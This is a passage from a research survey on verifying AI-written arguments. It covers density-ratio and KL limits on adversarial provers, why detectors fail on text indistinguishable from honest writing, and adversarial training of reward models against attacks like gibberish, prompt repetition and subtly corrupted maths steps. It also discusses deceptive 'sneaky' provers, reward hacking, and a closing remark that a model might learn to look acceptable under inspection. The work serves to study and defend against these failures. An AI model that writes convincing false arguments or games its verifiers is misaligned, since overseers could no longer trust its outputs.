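The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, but Cohen and colleagues had no evidence that the best-rewarded behaviour is generally simple. The ideal imitator also cannot be computed. Still, the result gives developers a reason to limit an argument's total KL divergence rather than its average per token. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations without raising the limit on total divergence, the average per token fell, but the share of empty replies stayed the same or rose. An adversary writing a long argument could likewise incur the divergence needed to start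 an unusual pattern once, then add little by continuing it.

They found that limiting total variation distance instead would be worse, even with a perfect imitation. They prefer a more cautious imitator, which keeps every hypothesis about the honest writer that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If people never make a certain argument under one of these hypotheses, the imitator gives that argument a probability of zero. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help.

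If the cautious imitator keeps the true hypothesis, it never gives a text more probability than the honest writer does. Limiting the prover's probability for a text to some multiple of the imitator's therefore also limits it to that multiple of the honest writer's, so the original guarantee applies again. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the system would sometimes have to ask for help instead of answering.

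### Limiting selection instead of likelihood

Roger (2025) discusses a related problem in the informal note *Project*. Researchers who test language models want inputs that cause bad behaviour and could plausibly occur in ordinary use. Roger argues that two common tests of plausibility are wrong: whether an input looks realistic, and whether it has a high likelihood under a model of user messages.

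His example is a record of a model's actions with many timestamps, each precise to the millisecond. Someone could choose the digits to trigger bad behaviour, and the record would still look perfectly realistic. Measuring likelihood wouldn't expose the manipulation, because genuine records contain equally precise timestamps and are just as improbable. Six timestamps with three arbitrary digits each have $10^{18}$ combinations, and under a good model of such records, a deliberately chosen combination is about as likely as a random one.

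Roger proposes limiting how many candidate inputs a researcher may choose from. A language model samples text using random numbers, which a program can generate from a starting number called a seed. He would train a model to imitate ordinary users and admit only the texts it produces from the seeds 1 to $n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs expected in real use. If the researcher can find a harmful input among the texts from a million seeds, a similar one would probably turn up in a million ordinary uses. If only one of the $10^{18}$ timestamp combinations causes harm, the search will almost certainly fail, as it should.

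This is the best-of-$n$ limit again, so the density ratio is at most $n$. It also leaves an adversary far fewer texts to choose from than a perplexity cut-off does. In the earlier calculation, an adversary could choose any of about $10^{130}$ arguments of 200 tokens that were typical under the reference model. With a million seeds, it can choose from at most a million texts.

Trying a million seeds takes a lot of compute, so Roger suggests splitting the text. The searcher tries 1,000 seeds for the first half, keeps the most promising result, and tries 1,000 more for the second half. This takes 2,000 half-length samples instead of a million full ones. Each choice raises the density ratio by a factor of at most 1,000, so the total is still at most a million. He extends the idea to changing the seed at any point, but gives only a rough way to count the selection involved.

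The note contains no experiments and assumes that the model imitates users perfectly, which Roger calls somewhat unrealistic. It deals with ordinary users, not adversarial provers, but its reasoning carries over to provers because an honest argument also contains many free choices, such as names, examples and the order of steps. An adversary could use these choices to influence a verifier without writing anything unusual.

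### Enforcing the limit

A limit on the density ratio involves both $P(z)$ and $Q(z)$, but a reader of one text can estimate only $P(z)$. For example, the 56-dollar solution reads the same whether its sender writes it rarely or always.

A developer who controls the sampling can enforce a limit by fixing the number of samples. If outsiders may choose which argument to submit, the developer can accept only arguments that its own prover generated on its own servers, and count the attempts at each problem. This limit does not apply to outsiders who write their own text.

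The usual KL penalty doesn't cap how much more probable a text can be under a prover in training than under the honest prover. The developer also can't confirm a limit on this ratio from a sample of outputs, because the sample may not include the text with the highest ratio. A limit on each token's ratio is easy to enforce, but the allowed ratio compounds quickly with length. If each token can be up to 5% more probable than under the honest prover, a 200-token argument can be up to about 17,000 times more probable.

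A developer with access to both models could enforce a limit on whole arguments when the trained prover writes them. The developer would draw a text $z$ from the trained prover, keep it with probability $\min(1,\, kP(z)/Q(z))$, and otherwise submit a fresh sample from the honest prover. Kept texts contribute at most $kP(z)$ to the final probability of $z$, and replacements contribute at most $P(z)$, so the total is at most $(k+1)P(z)$. If an adversary always writes the 56-dollar solution in the same words and $k$ is 9, that solution appears just under 20% of the time.

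Other methods act on individual texts. A learned score may be accurate only on a model's typical responses, so *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of atypical ones before choosing the best of $N$. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gives a bonus during training only to responses whose likelihood under a reference model lies between two bounds. Without the lower bound, the model satisfied many more of the checkable instructions, but its quality score fell from 3.98 to 2.16. Without the upper bound, quality fell to 3.51 and responses became much longer. Of these variants, only the one with both bounds improved both instruction-following and quality. But bounds on each text don't limit the density ratio, since a prover could write the same acceptable text every time.

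A ratio limit also restricts provers that are better than the honest one. If the honest prover solves a hard problem in 0.1% of attempts, a prover with a ratio limit of 10 can solve it in at most 1%, however capable it is. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes the same objection to quantilizers, which become more dangerous as they become more useful. A developer who wants a prover to find arguments that the honest one would almost never write must allow a large ratio, and then needs a verifier that almost never accepts the honest prover's mistakes.

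## When false arguments cannot be told from honest ones

Limits on the density ratio or the KL divergence still let an adversary's texts differ from honest ones in ways a good test could detect. A developer might go further and allow only false arguments that nobody can tell from honest ones. This is the worst case for the verifier, although it sounds like the safest naturalness constraint.

### The verifier as a test

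Let $P$ be the distribution of honest arguments, $Q$ that of arguments for wrong answers and $d$ the total variation distance between them. A verifier is itself a test, since it accepts or rejects, so its acceptance rates on the two kinds of text differ by at most $d$. If $A$ is the set of texts it accepts,

$$P(A) - Q(A) \le d, \quad\text{so}\quad Q(A) \ge P(A) - d.$$

If a verifier accepts 95% of honest arguments and the distance $d$ is 0.1, it accepts at least 85% of the false ones. A larger model or better training can't change this, because the bound holds for every verifier that reads only these texts. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, restate the bound as a lemma that the share of honest arguments rejected plus the share of false ones accepted is at least $1-d$. At a distance of 0.1 the sum is at least 0.9, while deciding by coin toss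 gives a sum of 1.

On an ordinary maths problem, though, the distance can't be that small. A test can calculate that the paint bill is 75 dollars and flag every argument for 100. If the honest prover is wrong 10% of the time and the adversary is always wrong, this test shows that the distance is at least 0.9.

The distance between the distributions of honest and false arguments can be small when the text doesn't show whether the claim is true. Suppose an honest prover copies a shop's monthly coat sales from its ledger into a report, and a dishonest one writes a wrong number instead, chosen so that over many shops the false reports have the same distribution as the honest ones. The distance is then zero, and a reader who sees only the report can do no better than guess.

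In maths, false arguments can be indistinguishable from honest ones only relative to a limited class of tests, such as those a small model can carry out. The inequality still holds if $d$ is the largest gap that any test in the class can find, as long as the verifier is in the class.

### Detection from one text and from many

Many verifiers output a score and leave the cut-off to the developer. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, bound the AUROC of any such score. They were studying how to tell machine text from human text, but their theorem holds for any two distributions:

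$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + d - \frac{d^2}{2}.$$

By the inequality above, the share of machine text that a detector flags at any cut-off exceeds the share of human text it flags by at most $d$. Averaging this limit over all false-alarm rates gives the formula. At a distance of 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.595, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a distance of about 0.55. Catching 90% of machine text while flagging only 1% of human text requires a distance of at least 0.89.

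Sadasivan and colleagues expected the distance between a language model's text and the text it imitates to shrink as models improved. Their evidence came from an artificial language with three-token texts and from four GPT-2 models, for which they estimated the distance after merging the whole vocabulary into five groups. In both cases, the distance was smaller for larger models.

Detectors have improved since then. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked language models to identify the source of both the prose and the ideas in a document. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right 27% of the time, and current frontier models average 91%. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram, a commercial detector, on scientific abstracts. Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts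 and missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of the machine-rewritten ones, depending on the field. By the inequality, the distance between the two kinds of abstract was at least about 0.55 in the hardest field and 0.73 in the easiest, subject to sampling error.

Machine-written text is much harder to detect when the writer tries to disguise it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that detectors caught fewer than 4% of machine-written abstracts after a program had rewritten them to seem human. This doesn't prove that the distance between the rewritten abstracts and human writing was small, since a different test might still have told them apart. A successful test puts a lower bound on that distance, but no upper bound follows from a failed test. A developer can therefore show that false arguments are distinguishable from honest ones, but when tests fail, can report only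 that the ones tried so far found no difference.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply to Sadasivan and colleagues that a detector often has many texts from the same source, such as the posts from one social media account, so small differences between human and machine text add up. If the texts are independent and the two distributions are not identical, the distance between the distributions of human and machine collections approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of texts needed to tell them apart grows as $1/d^2$, where $d$ is the distance between the distributions for a single text.

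Suppose a test flags 45% of an honest prover's arguments and 55% of a dishonest prover's. A developer collects 100 arguments from one prover and calls the prover dishonest if the test flags more than half of them. This verdict is wrong about 16% of the time, or about 2% with 400 arguments. If the gap between the two rates were half as large, the developer would need 1,600 arguments to keep the error rate at about 2%. Chakraborty and colleagues show that a detector needs more texts when they are related, such as several on one topic, because each one adds less information.

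In one experiment, a simple word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.73 on single texts and 0.97 on pairs from the same source. The improvement was predicted, but its size is surprising. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, a second text would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so the pairing may have helped the classifier in some other way, for example by giving it more training examples.

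The reply helps a verifier less than it helps a social media company. Evidence from 400 arguments can expose a dishonest prover, but it doesn't show which arguments are false. If all 400 argue for wrong answers and the verifier has judged each as it arrived, the earlier inequality implies that the verifier has already accepted about 340 or more of them. A prover can also be dishonest only occasionally. If 5% of its arguments are dishonest and the rest are exactly like honest ones, the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.005, and the developer needs about 160,000 arguments instead of 400 to detect the dishonesty.

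### From detecting machines to detecting falsehood

The inequality applies to false arguments just as it does to machine text. Machine-text detectors mostly don't transfer, however, because they rely on differences between how people and machines write, and an honest and a dishonest prover may well be the same model.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested whether a classifier could tell false machine-written sentences from true ones. They had a language model called Grover add a one-sentence answer to a question about a news article, and people checked whether the answer was true. A responsible user would keep only the true sentences and a malicious user only the false ones, but the same model wrote both. A classifier trained on examples of both was right 71% of the time, compared with 51% for always giving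 the more common label and 56% for a rule that used only sentence length. On short answers, the classifier's accuracy fell to 62%.

The same kind of classifier was right 95% of the time when it only had to tell whether a human-written article ended with a single machine-written sentence. Its accuracy was lowest, at 53%, on articles that Schuster and colleagues had altered by deleting one "not" and inserting another elsewhere. A current model would presumably judge the answers better because it knows more about the world, but a style test is supposed to work without such knowledge of content.

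Human-written news shows a similar split. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which stylistic features separated highly partisan articles from mainstream ones with an F1 score of 0.78, but fake news from real news with a score of only 0.46.

People may even find it easier to judge whether a text is true than whether a machine wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants read true and false texts written by language models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They recognised the true texts as machine-written 44.6% of the time and the false ones 58.6% of the time. They correctly judged whether the content was true for 65.8% of the true texts and 75.1% of the false ones, though they may already have known something about the subjects. So the detection rate for machine text does not predict how well a verifier will detect false arguments.

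### Tests that see style but not content

The inequality need not hold for a verifier that is stronger than the tests that define indistinguishability. Suppose a developer blanks out every number in the paint solutions and trains a classifier on what remains. The solution with 3.25 and the one with 2.875 become almost identical, so the classifier can barely tell them apart. A verifier that can divide might still accept 95% of honest solutions and only 25% of the faulty ones. The inequality doesn't rule out this gap of 0.7, because the verifier isn't one of the tests that ignore numbers.

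Kirchner and colleagues' small discriminator was in the same position when it could no longer tell their two provers apart. A stronger verifier could still have found something the discriminator missed, but the discriminator's failure doesn't show that their verifier did.

Some theory suggests that a test built only from honest examples will be poor at judging truth. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, consider a detector that receives a growing list of true statements and must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether everything a model outputs is true. They prove this impossible for most collections of possible worlds, where each world is a set of true statements. For example, suppose the true statements could be an infinite set or any finite part of it. After any number of examples, the truth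 might be exactly what the detector has seen, or it might include much more. The detector can't tell whether a new statement is false or true but not yet listed.

If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, the task becomes possible for every countable collection of worlds. Karbasi and colleagues allow the detector unlimited time and computing, and it judges a model's whole output instead of a single argument, so the theorem doesn't predict error rates. But naturalness tests are usually calibrated on honest text alone, and the theorem gives a reason to expect them to miss falsehood.

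### Information that the text doesn't contain

A verifier can also do better by using information besides the argument. The bound then applies to the argument and that information together, and the distance between honest and dishonest cases can be much larger. The distance between the honest and dishonest sales reports is zero, but a verifier with the ledger can tell which reports are honest. If the argument is about what a program outputs, the verifier can run the program.

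Schuster and colleagues gave the same news task to two volunteers. One judged the added sentences using only the article and had an F1 score of 0.68, slightly below the classifier's 0.71. The other could also consult other sources and scored 0.84. With one person in each condition and about 100 examples, the size of the gain is uncertain.

The extra information must be something the prover can't shape. Running a program, for instance, helps less if the prover has learned to pass the kind of test the verifier will use, as Wen and colleagues' programming model had.

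### Asking the prover

A verifier can generate new evidence by questioning the prover. Suppose a prover claims that two bottles contain different wines, and the verifier can't taste any difference. Anyone can write a fluent tasting note, so the written argument is weak evidence. But the verifier can secretly toss a coin to choose a bottle, pour a glass from it, and ask the prover which bottle it came from. If the wines are the same, the prover has a 1 in 1,024 chance of answering correctly ten times in a row.

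Canonne and colleagues analyse this method for a seller who claims that a dataset differs from some reference distribution. The verifier secretly draws one item from either the dataset or the reference, and the seller guesses which. If the total variation distance between the two is $e$, the best strategy is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{e}{2}$. An honest seller whose data are at a distance of 0.9 can therefore succeed 95% of the time, while a seller whose data are at a distance of 0.1 can't exceed 55%. By repeating the question, the verifier can distinguish these cases with a number of samples that doesn't depend on how many values the data can take. Without the seller's answers, the number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to the number of possible values.

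The method needs a difference for the prover to demonstrate, so it doesn't work for the opposite claim, that a dataset matches the reference. For a uniform reference, the number of samples a verifier needs to check that claim grows with the square root of the number of possible values, even with a prover's help. The prover's answers add nothing because the verifier could work out for itself how an honest prover would answer.

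Questions also help only if the verifier can judge the replies. The wine verifier can because it knows how the coin landed, but the language model that cross-examined answers to Humanity's Last Exam did not have the correct answers to check against.

### Imitating honest text or aiming for acceptance

Two provers whose text is at the same distance from honest text can behave very differently if one is trained only to imitate and the other is also rewarded when the verifier accepts. The discussion so far has not depended on how the adversary came to write text close to honest text.

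Suppose the honest prover causes a false acceptance on 2% of problems, and another prover's distribution over all its arguments, right and wrong, stays within a distance of 0.1 of the honest prover's. The second prover's false acceptance rate is then at most 12%. If it is trained for acceptance, it can get almost that high by copying the honest prover nine times in ten and otherwise writing an argument that the verifier wrongly accepts. A prover trained to imitate the honest one could be at the same distance, but its training doesn't favor those arguments. Its text might differ from honest text in wording or in unintended mistakes.

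Those mistakes can still be serious. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A person stacking blocks succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over exactly as the person does. By several natural measures, its best imitation is to fail every time. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, which the person never does, its KL divergence from the person is infinite. If it always fails, the divergence is only about 3 nats. Succeeding more often doesn't reduce the total variation distance either, which is 0.95 for any robot that fails at least 5% of the time.

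A weak prover that imitates a strong one could go wrong in the same way. If it can reproduce the common mistakes but not the correct solutions, training it to resemble the strong prover may push it towards the mistakes, and it would then write false arguments without any pressure to deceive.

Christiano proposes a remedy in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. A person called Hugh always completes the task, but tries to make his work look like that of Arthur, an AI system. Arthur tries to make his work look like Hugh's. A second AI system, Eva, sees both results and guesses which is whose, and Arthur is rewarded only when Eva guesses wrong. In the block example, the person could slow down and take ten seconds, so that the robot can match a successful attempt. The scheme fails if Hugh and Arthur have no method in common, for example if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl.

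Arthur gets no reward for convincing anyone that the task is done. Christiano considers this important because an AI system might be able to manipulate people before it can imitate them. By contrast, the reward for Kirchner and colleagues' deceptive prover depended on the verifier's score.

The scheme requires Eva to learn to tell success from failure, which is demanding. If she can, she can identify Arthur whenever he fails, because Hugh never fails. If she can judge only style, Arthur can satisfy her with a well-written wrong solution. The essay reports no experiments, but its reasoning shows that imitation protects against false arguments only to the extent that the test of imitation can detect them.

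### Weak tests and strong tests

If natural text is defined by indistinguishability, weak tests leave deception in the threat set, while tests as strong as the verifier already exclude everything the verifier could detect.

The weak option is less troubling. A developer should want the threat set to include deception, because a robustness claim that left it out would be nearly useless. A style test removes strange text, but the verifier still has to find the false steps without the test's help, which it may be able to do. The distance the test measures doesn't predict how many false arguments the verifier will accept, so the developer has to measure false acceptance directly, on arguments that pass the test.

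When the tests are strong, the result depends on which distributions the developer compares. If she requires the false arguments themselves to look honest to every test as good as the verifier, the threat set consists of false arguments that the verifier mostly accepts. Retraining doesn't help as long as the class of tests grows to include each new verifier, because the constraint then admits only false arguments that the new verifier also mostly accepts. If no such arguments exist, the threat set is empty and the claim of robustness is vacuously true.

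If she instead compares everything the prover writes with everything the honest prover writes, a small distance means that the prover fools the verifier only slightly more often than the honest one does, as in the calculation with 2% and 12%. The verifier is also still useful, since it can reject the honest prover's mistakes. But the test that establishes the small distance must detect wrong answers that the verifier accepted, so it has to be better than the verifier at detecting wrong answers.

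This is less circular than it seems, because the test can use resources that the verifier won't have when it is in use. In training, a developer can use problems with known answers, run slow checks or pay experts to examine a sample. Such a test compares the prover with the honest one on content as well as style, but it covers only problems like those in the sample. For problems that nobody can check, the developer has only the weaker test.

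## Training a verifier on natural attacks only

A developer can apply the naturalness constraint to the false arguments used in training, as well as to the texts that a finished verifier must withstand. Training only on natural attacks focuses the verifier on errors that a real prover is likely to make, but leaves it untrained on stranger attacks.

### The adversarial training loop

In adversarial training, an attacker looks for inputs that a model gets wrong, and the developer trains the model on them with the correct labels. The attacker then looks for weaknesses in the retrained model, and the cycle repeats. For a verifier $v$, the aim is

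$$\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{z \in S(x)} L(v, x, z)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a problem and $S(x)$ is the set of arguments that the attacker may write about it. The loss $L$ is high when the verifier accepts a false argument or rejects a correct one. The attacker searches for the argument with the highest loss, and training lowers that loss on average. Real attackers find only some of the damaging arguments. Developers also add honest arguments to the training data so that the verifier doesn't learn to reject everything.

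A naturalness constraint makes $S(x)$ smaller. Text outside $S(x)$ doesn't contribute to the loss, so the verifier may keep accepting it no matter how long training lasts.

One way to impose the constraint is through the attacker's reward. Suppose an attacker receives 1 for each false acceptance and loses 0.01 for every nat of surprisal beyond that of honest text. In the earlier invented example, the 20 tokens of gibberish add 170 nats, for a penalty of 1.7, so the attacker never gains by writing them. The false step adds 6 nats, for a penalty of only 0.06. If the penalty per nat were a tenth as large, the gibberish's penalty would be 0.17, and the attacker would gain by writing it whenever it caused a false acceptance.

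A filter on the attacker's outputs sets a firmer limit. But if the filter doesn't affect the reward, the developer may end up discarding almost everything the attacker writes. The choice of attacker model can also keep attacks natural, since a chat model trained only briefly as an attacker will mostly keep writing ordinary sentences.

### Unrealistic attacks as a cheap substitute

Realistic attacks can be slow to generate. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether training on unrealistic attacks, which are faster to generate, protects a model against realistic ones. The result was different in each of the three fields they studied.

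For text, they trained a small classifier on misspelled words from one program or on synonyms from TextFooler. They then attacked it with PWWS, another synonym program, which was not used in training. The table gives the share of attacked texts that the classifier still labelled correctly.

| Attacks used in training | Film reviews | Offensive tweets | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 18% | 32% |
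| Misspellings | 20% | 28% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 28% | 45% | 46% |

Training on misspellings helped, but training on synonyms helped more, even when the misspelling training ran up to four times as long. The best classifier still failed on more than half of the attacked texts. The label "realistic" also overstates the quality of TextFooler's attacks, since readers had judged that its changes preserved meaning poorly. Its attacks were harder to undo, though. A spelling corrector removed 87% of the successful misspelling attacks and only 7% of TextFooler's.

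The second field was the detection of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Real traffic follows certain rules, such as that the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the average bytes per connection. None of the unrealistic examples followed all the rules, yet detectors retrained on them caught every realistic attack in three datasets. The original detectors had caught 0%, 71% and 85%. Both kinds of attack had relied most heavily on the same feature, the amount of data sent from one port.

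Malware detection gave the opposite result. The realistic attack altered working programs and checked that they still ran, which took about 45 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for the fastest unrealistic attack. The original detector recognised 76% of the altered malware. Retraining on realistic examples raised this to 95%, but retraining on three unrealistic attacks left it between 75% and 77%, even though one of the three obeyed all the known rules about file features. Using four times as many examples didn't help either.

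Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples help when they change the model's input in the same direction as realistic ones. The directions were indeed much less alike for malware than for text or botnets. But they were about as similar for text as for botnets, yet the text classifier gained only partial protection, so direction can't be the whole explanation.

If the same pattern holds for arguments, training a verifier on gibberish would do little to help it notice the wrong quotient in the paint problem, because gibberish and arithmetic errors exploit different weaknesses. The study doesn't show whether training on realistic attacks protects a model against unrealistic ones, which a developer who trains only on natural arguments would need to know.

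### Rewarding strangeness

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, applied something like a naturalness constraint in reverse. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacker to write answers that a reward model scores highly even though they are unlike its training data. To recognise such answers, it uses a second reward model. The attacker earns

$$R_1 - \lambda R_2$$

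if the target's score $R_1$ is above the average for an ordinary chat model's answers to the same prompt, and much less otherwise. $R_2$ is the second model's score, and $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12. With $\lambda = 10$, an answer that scores 1 with the target and −3 with the second model earns 31, while one that scores 1 with both earns −9. A filter then keeps only answers on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary ones.

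The attacks worked on three leading reward models of the time. Human annotators agreed that the highly scored answer was the worse of two in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. One model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts despite gibberish in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues then hardened smaller reward models with 8 billion parameters. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than a strange one, and retrained the models from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

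They also used the hardened models for ordinary RLHF, in which the chat model gets no extra reward for strange answers. The chat model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. So training on strange answers gave some protection against a more ordinary kind of optimisation, but it took about three times as much compute as standard RLHF.

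This method needs no human labels because it assumes that very strange answers are bad. In a test with simulated preferences, disagreement between the reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with quality on the attacker's answers, but only −0.05 on ordinary ones. Disagreement would therefore be nearly useless for labelling fluent false arguments. If both models accept the 56-dollar solution to the coat problem, training gives the attacker no incentive to write it.

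Pairing strange answers with ordinary ones may also teach a reward model to act as a naturalness filter, marking down odd text without judging its content any better. That would stop gibberish but could also penalise honest writers with an unusual style. Using many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting chat models worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the attacks being too similar.

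### Corrupting correct work

An attacker that introduces an error into correct work stays much closer to honest text. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025), a generator rewrites one correct step of a mathematical solution, and a process reward model judges whether the new step is correct. The generator receives a reward of 1 for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the reward model catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct.

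The reward also enforces the constraint, through a KL penalty on the generator for moving away from its original weights. Filters then require the new step to be between half and twice as long as the original, with roughly a third of the characters changed at most. Its meaning must be similar to the original's, as measured by a text-embedding model, but not almost identical. Programs then compare the numbers and algebra with the original to decide whether the step is wrong.

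One example uses a die with faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd faces double, and if it is even, the even faces halve. The question asks for the probability that the second roll is a 2. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it correctly found a probability of 1/3 following an odd roll and 1/6 following an even one, but took their unweighted average and got 1/4. Even rolls are twice as likely as odd ones, so the correct answer is 2/9. A naturalness constraint should leave this kind of error in the training set, because the arithmetic is correct and only the method is wrong. However, the later examples in the paper differ from the printed original by more than the edit limit seems to allow, so it is unclear how strictly the filter was applied.

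Juneja and colleagues tested the reward model by using it to guide four solvers on five sets of math problems. They report that accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher than with the strongest rival reward model, although a simple average of the results in their table gives a gain of about 2.3 points. The reward model also remained useful when a solver trained against it. Gemma-3-12B reached 86.8% on one problem set, compared with 83.0% when trained against the rival.

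These tests don't measure resistance to an attacker, because the solvers were trying to be right when they made mistakes. They did show that the reward model repeatedly failed to catch theorems applied where their conditions don't hold, such as a test for alternating series used on a series whose signs don't alternate. The researchers suspect that their 8-billion-parameter generator was too weak to write such errors convincingly. A verifier can stay weak on a natural kind of error because the attacker never learned to produce it.

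### Giving the attacker the answer

An attacker that writes whole solutions may also be unable to identify a wrong answer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* gives the true answer to the deceptive model, called the "sneaky translator". It also receives a rough solution from a separate solver, and may adapt that solution or invent a flawed one. A faithful translator rewrites the rough solution clearly and keeps its answer. Both translators are versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier has 1.5 billion.

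The sneaky translator's text is unfiltered. It stays fairly ordinary because the translator is a chat model told to write clearly, and it is trained with a very small KL penalty and a method that can make only limited changes to its weights.

The printed examples use a problem about a library that lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, so the correct total is 168. Before training, the sneaky translator calculated 168, added 42 again to get 210, and wrote that its solution would convince the verifier. After eight rounds, it gave today's 126 books as the total. The solver had made the same mistake before its own training, so the attack now resembled an honest error.

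In the second round, the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing false solutions, so the verifier had presumably become harder to fool. The faithful translator was right on 56.9% of test problems, close to the solver's 57.0%, while a single prover trained in the style of Kirchner and colleagues was right on 22.3%. The set-up therefore preserves accuracy, but these results provide little evidence about soundness because only the game's own attacker tested the verifier.

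### Writing from likely tokens

The most direct use of likelihood is in Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*. They wanted harmful responses that a reward model would score too highly. They first trained a language model $\pi$ on reversed preferences, so that it tended to write harmful responses. At each position, their program considers only the $k$ tokens that $\pi$ finds most likely and picks the token $t$ with the highest value of

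$$r(t) + \alpha \log \pi(t).$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward model's score for the response so far with $t$ added, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on fluency. A perplexity cut-off on the whole text allows one out-of-place "giraffe" in a long argument, but the limit on candidates prevents this program from writing "giraffe" wherever it is not among the most likely continuations.

The program also looks for good responses that the reward model scores too low, which helps protect completeness. Pathmanathan and Huang added the failures the program found to the training data, increasing the number of pairs by about 10%, and retrained the reward model.

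They then tested it on changes the program had not made: padding, harmful words in capitals, repeated harmful phrases and misspelled harmful words. On average, these changes reduced the retrained model's accuracy less than the original's, although capitalization did not. Accuracy on unchanged responses fell by only one or two points, which could be chance with 512 test examples. So training on fluent attacks can carry over to somewhat stranger text. But another language model made the changes without searching for the text the reward model would score highest, so this is a much easier test than an adaptive attack.

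| Study | What the attacker could write | Test on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | Any response, with a reward for strangeness | Ordinary RLHF |
| Juneja and colleagues | Small changes to a correct step | Solvers' own mistakes, and training against the score |
| *Mitigating Legibility Tax* | A whole solution with a wrong answer | None |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Responses made of likely tokens | Four fixed kinds of change |

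These tests leave open how the retrained models would respond to gibberish from a program like GCG.

### Choosing which attacks to train on

One reason to train on natural attacks alone is that an attacker rewarded only for acceptance learns whatever works most easily, which may be a meaningless string or a stock phrase. The developer spends a round of training on that trick, and the attacker moves on to the next. Meanwhile, the verifier learns little about wrong quotients or misused percentages, which occur even without an adversary. A naturalness constraint pushes the attacker towards these errors, and a filter can handle much of the gibberish with less effort.

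But natural attacks are harder to label. The developer needs known answers or reference solutions to confirm that a fluent argument is false, so training covers only problems that someone can already check. Pathmanathan and Huang had no such reference for harmful responses. They relied on the model that wrote each response to make it harmful, and suggested collecting human judgements as an improvement.

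The main objection to training only on natural attacks is that the verifier remains untrained on other strings. If the developer relies on a filter to block them, the filter has to reject everything that the training attacker couldn't have written. Most filters are looser than that. For example, a verifier may be trained on small changes to correct steps but used with a perplexity cut-off that also admits flattery, padding and near-empty answers. An attacker can look for weaknesses among the strings that pass the filter but fall outside the training attacker's range.

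A mixture of natural and strange text may be the best compromise. Zhao and colleagues improved their judge with a batch of near-empty answers, and Adv-RM needed only about 1,000 strange pairs, so a developer could train mostly on natural errors and add a small batch for each known kind of strange text. The verifier would still need testing against an attacker that isn't limited to natural text or to the kinds of strange text in those batches.

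### Describing attacks that nobody can write

All of these methods need an attacker that can write the damaging text. Paul Christiano has pointed out that a model might fail on inputs that nobody can produce during training. For example, a model could behave well until it reads the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a factoring challenge. No attacker can write that input now because the factors are unknown, but it could become realistic once somebody finds them.

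Christiano's relaxed adversarial training asks the adversary only to describe a class of inputs, such as "texts that contain the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer, assisted by AI, judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on inputs of that kind, and training penalises the model if so. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, developed the idea further and weighted the penalty by how likely the class is to occur. For a class $A$ and an input $x$ from real use, the penalty is

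$$P(x \in A) \times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour} \mid x \in A).$$

If one input in 10,000 belongs to the class and the model fails on half of those, the penalty is 0.00005. The adversary looks for the class with the largest penalty. Naturalness becomes a weight instead of a cut-off, so a string that nobody would send counts for almost nothing, even if the model is certain to fail on it.

The proposal would need adapting to cover a verifier's false acceptances, because it concerns serious misbehaviour and Christiano counts honest mistakes as acceptable. The weights would also have to change, because an adversarial prover can make a rare class of arguments common once it discovers that they work. If the adversarial prover's density ratio is at most $k$, the developer could weight the class by $k$ times its probability under the honest prover, capped at 1.

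The overseer's job is the hardest because it must predict failures without any examples to run. Hubinger expects this to require tools for understanding a model's internals, and considers building them the central problem. The model might also learn to look acceptable under inspection without being acceptable.

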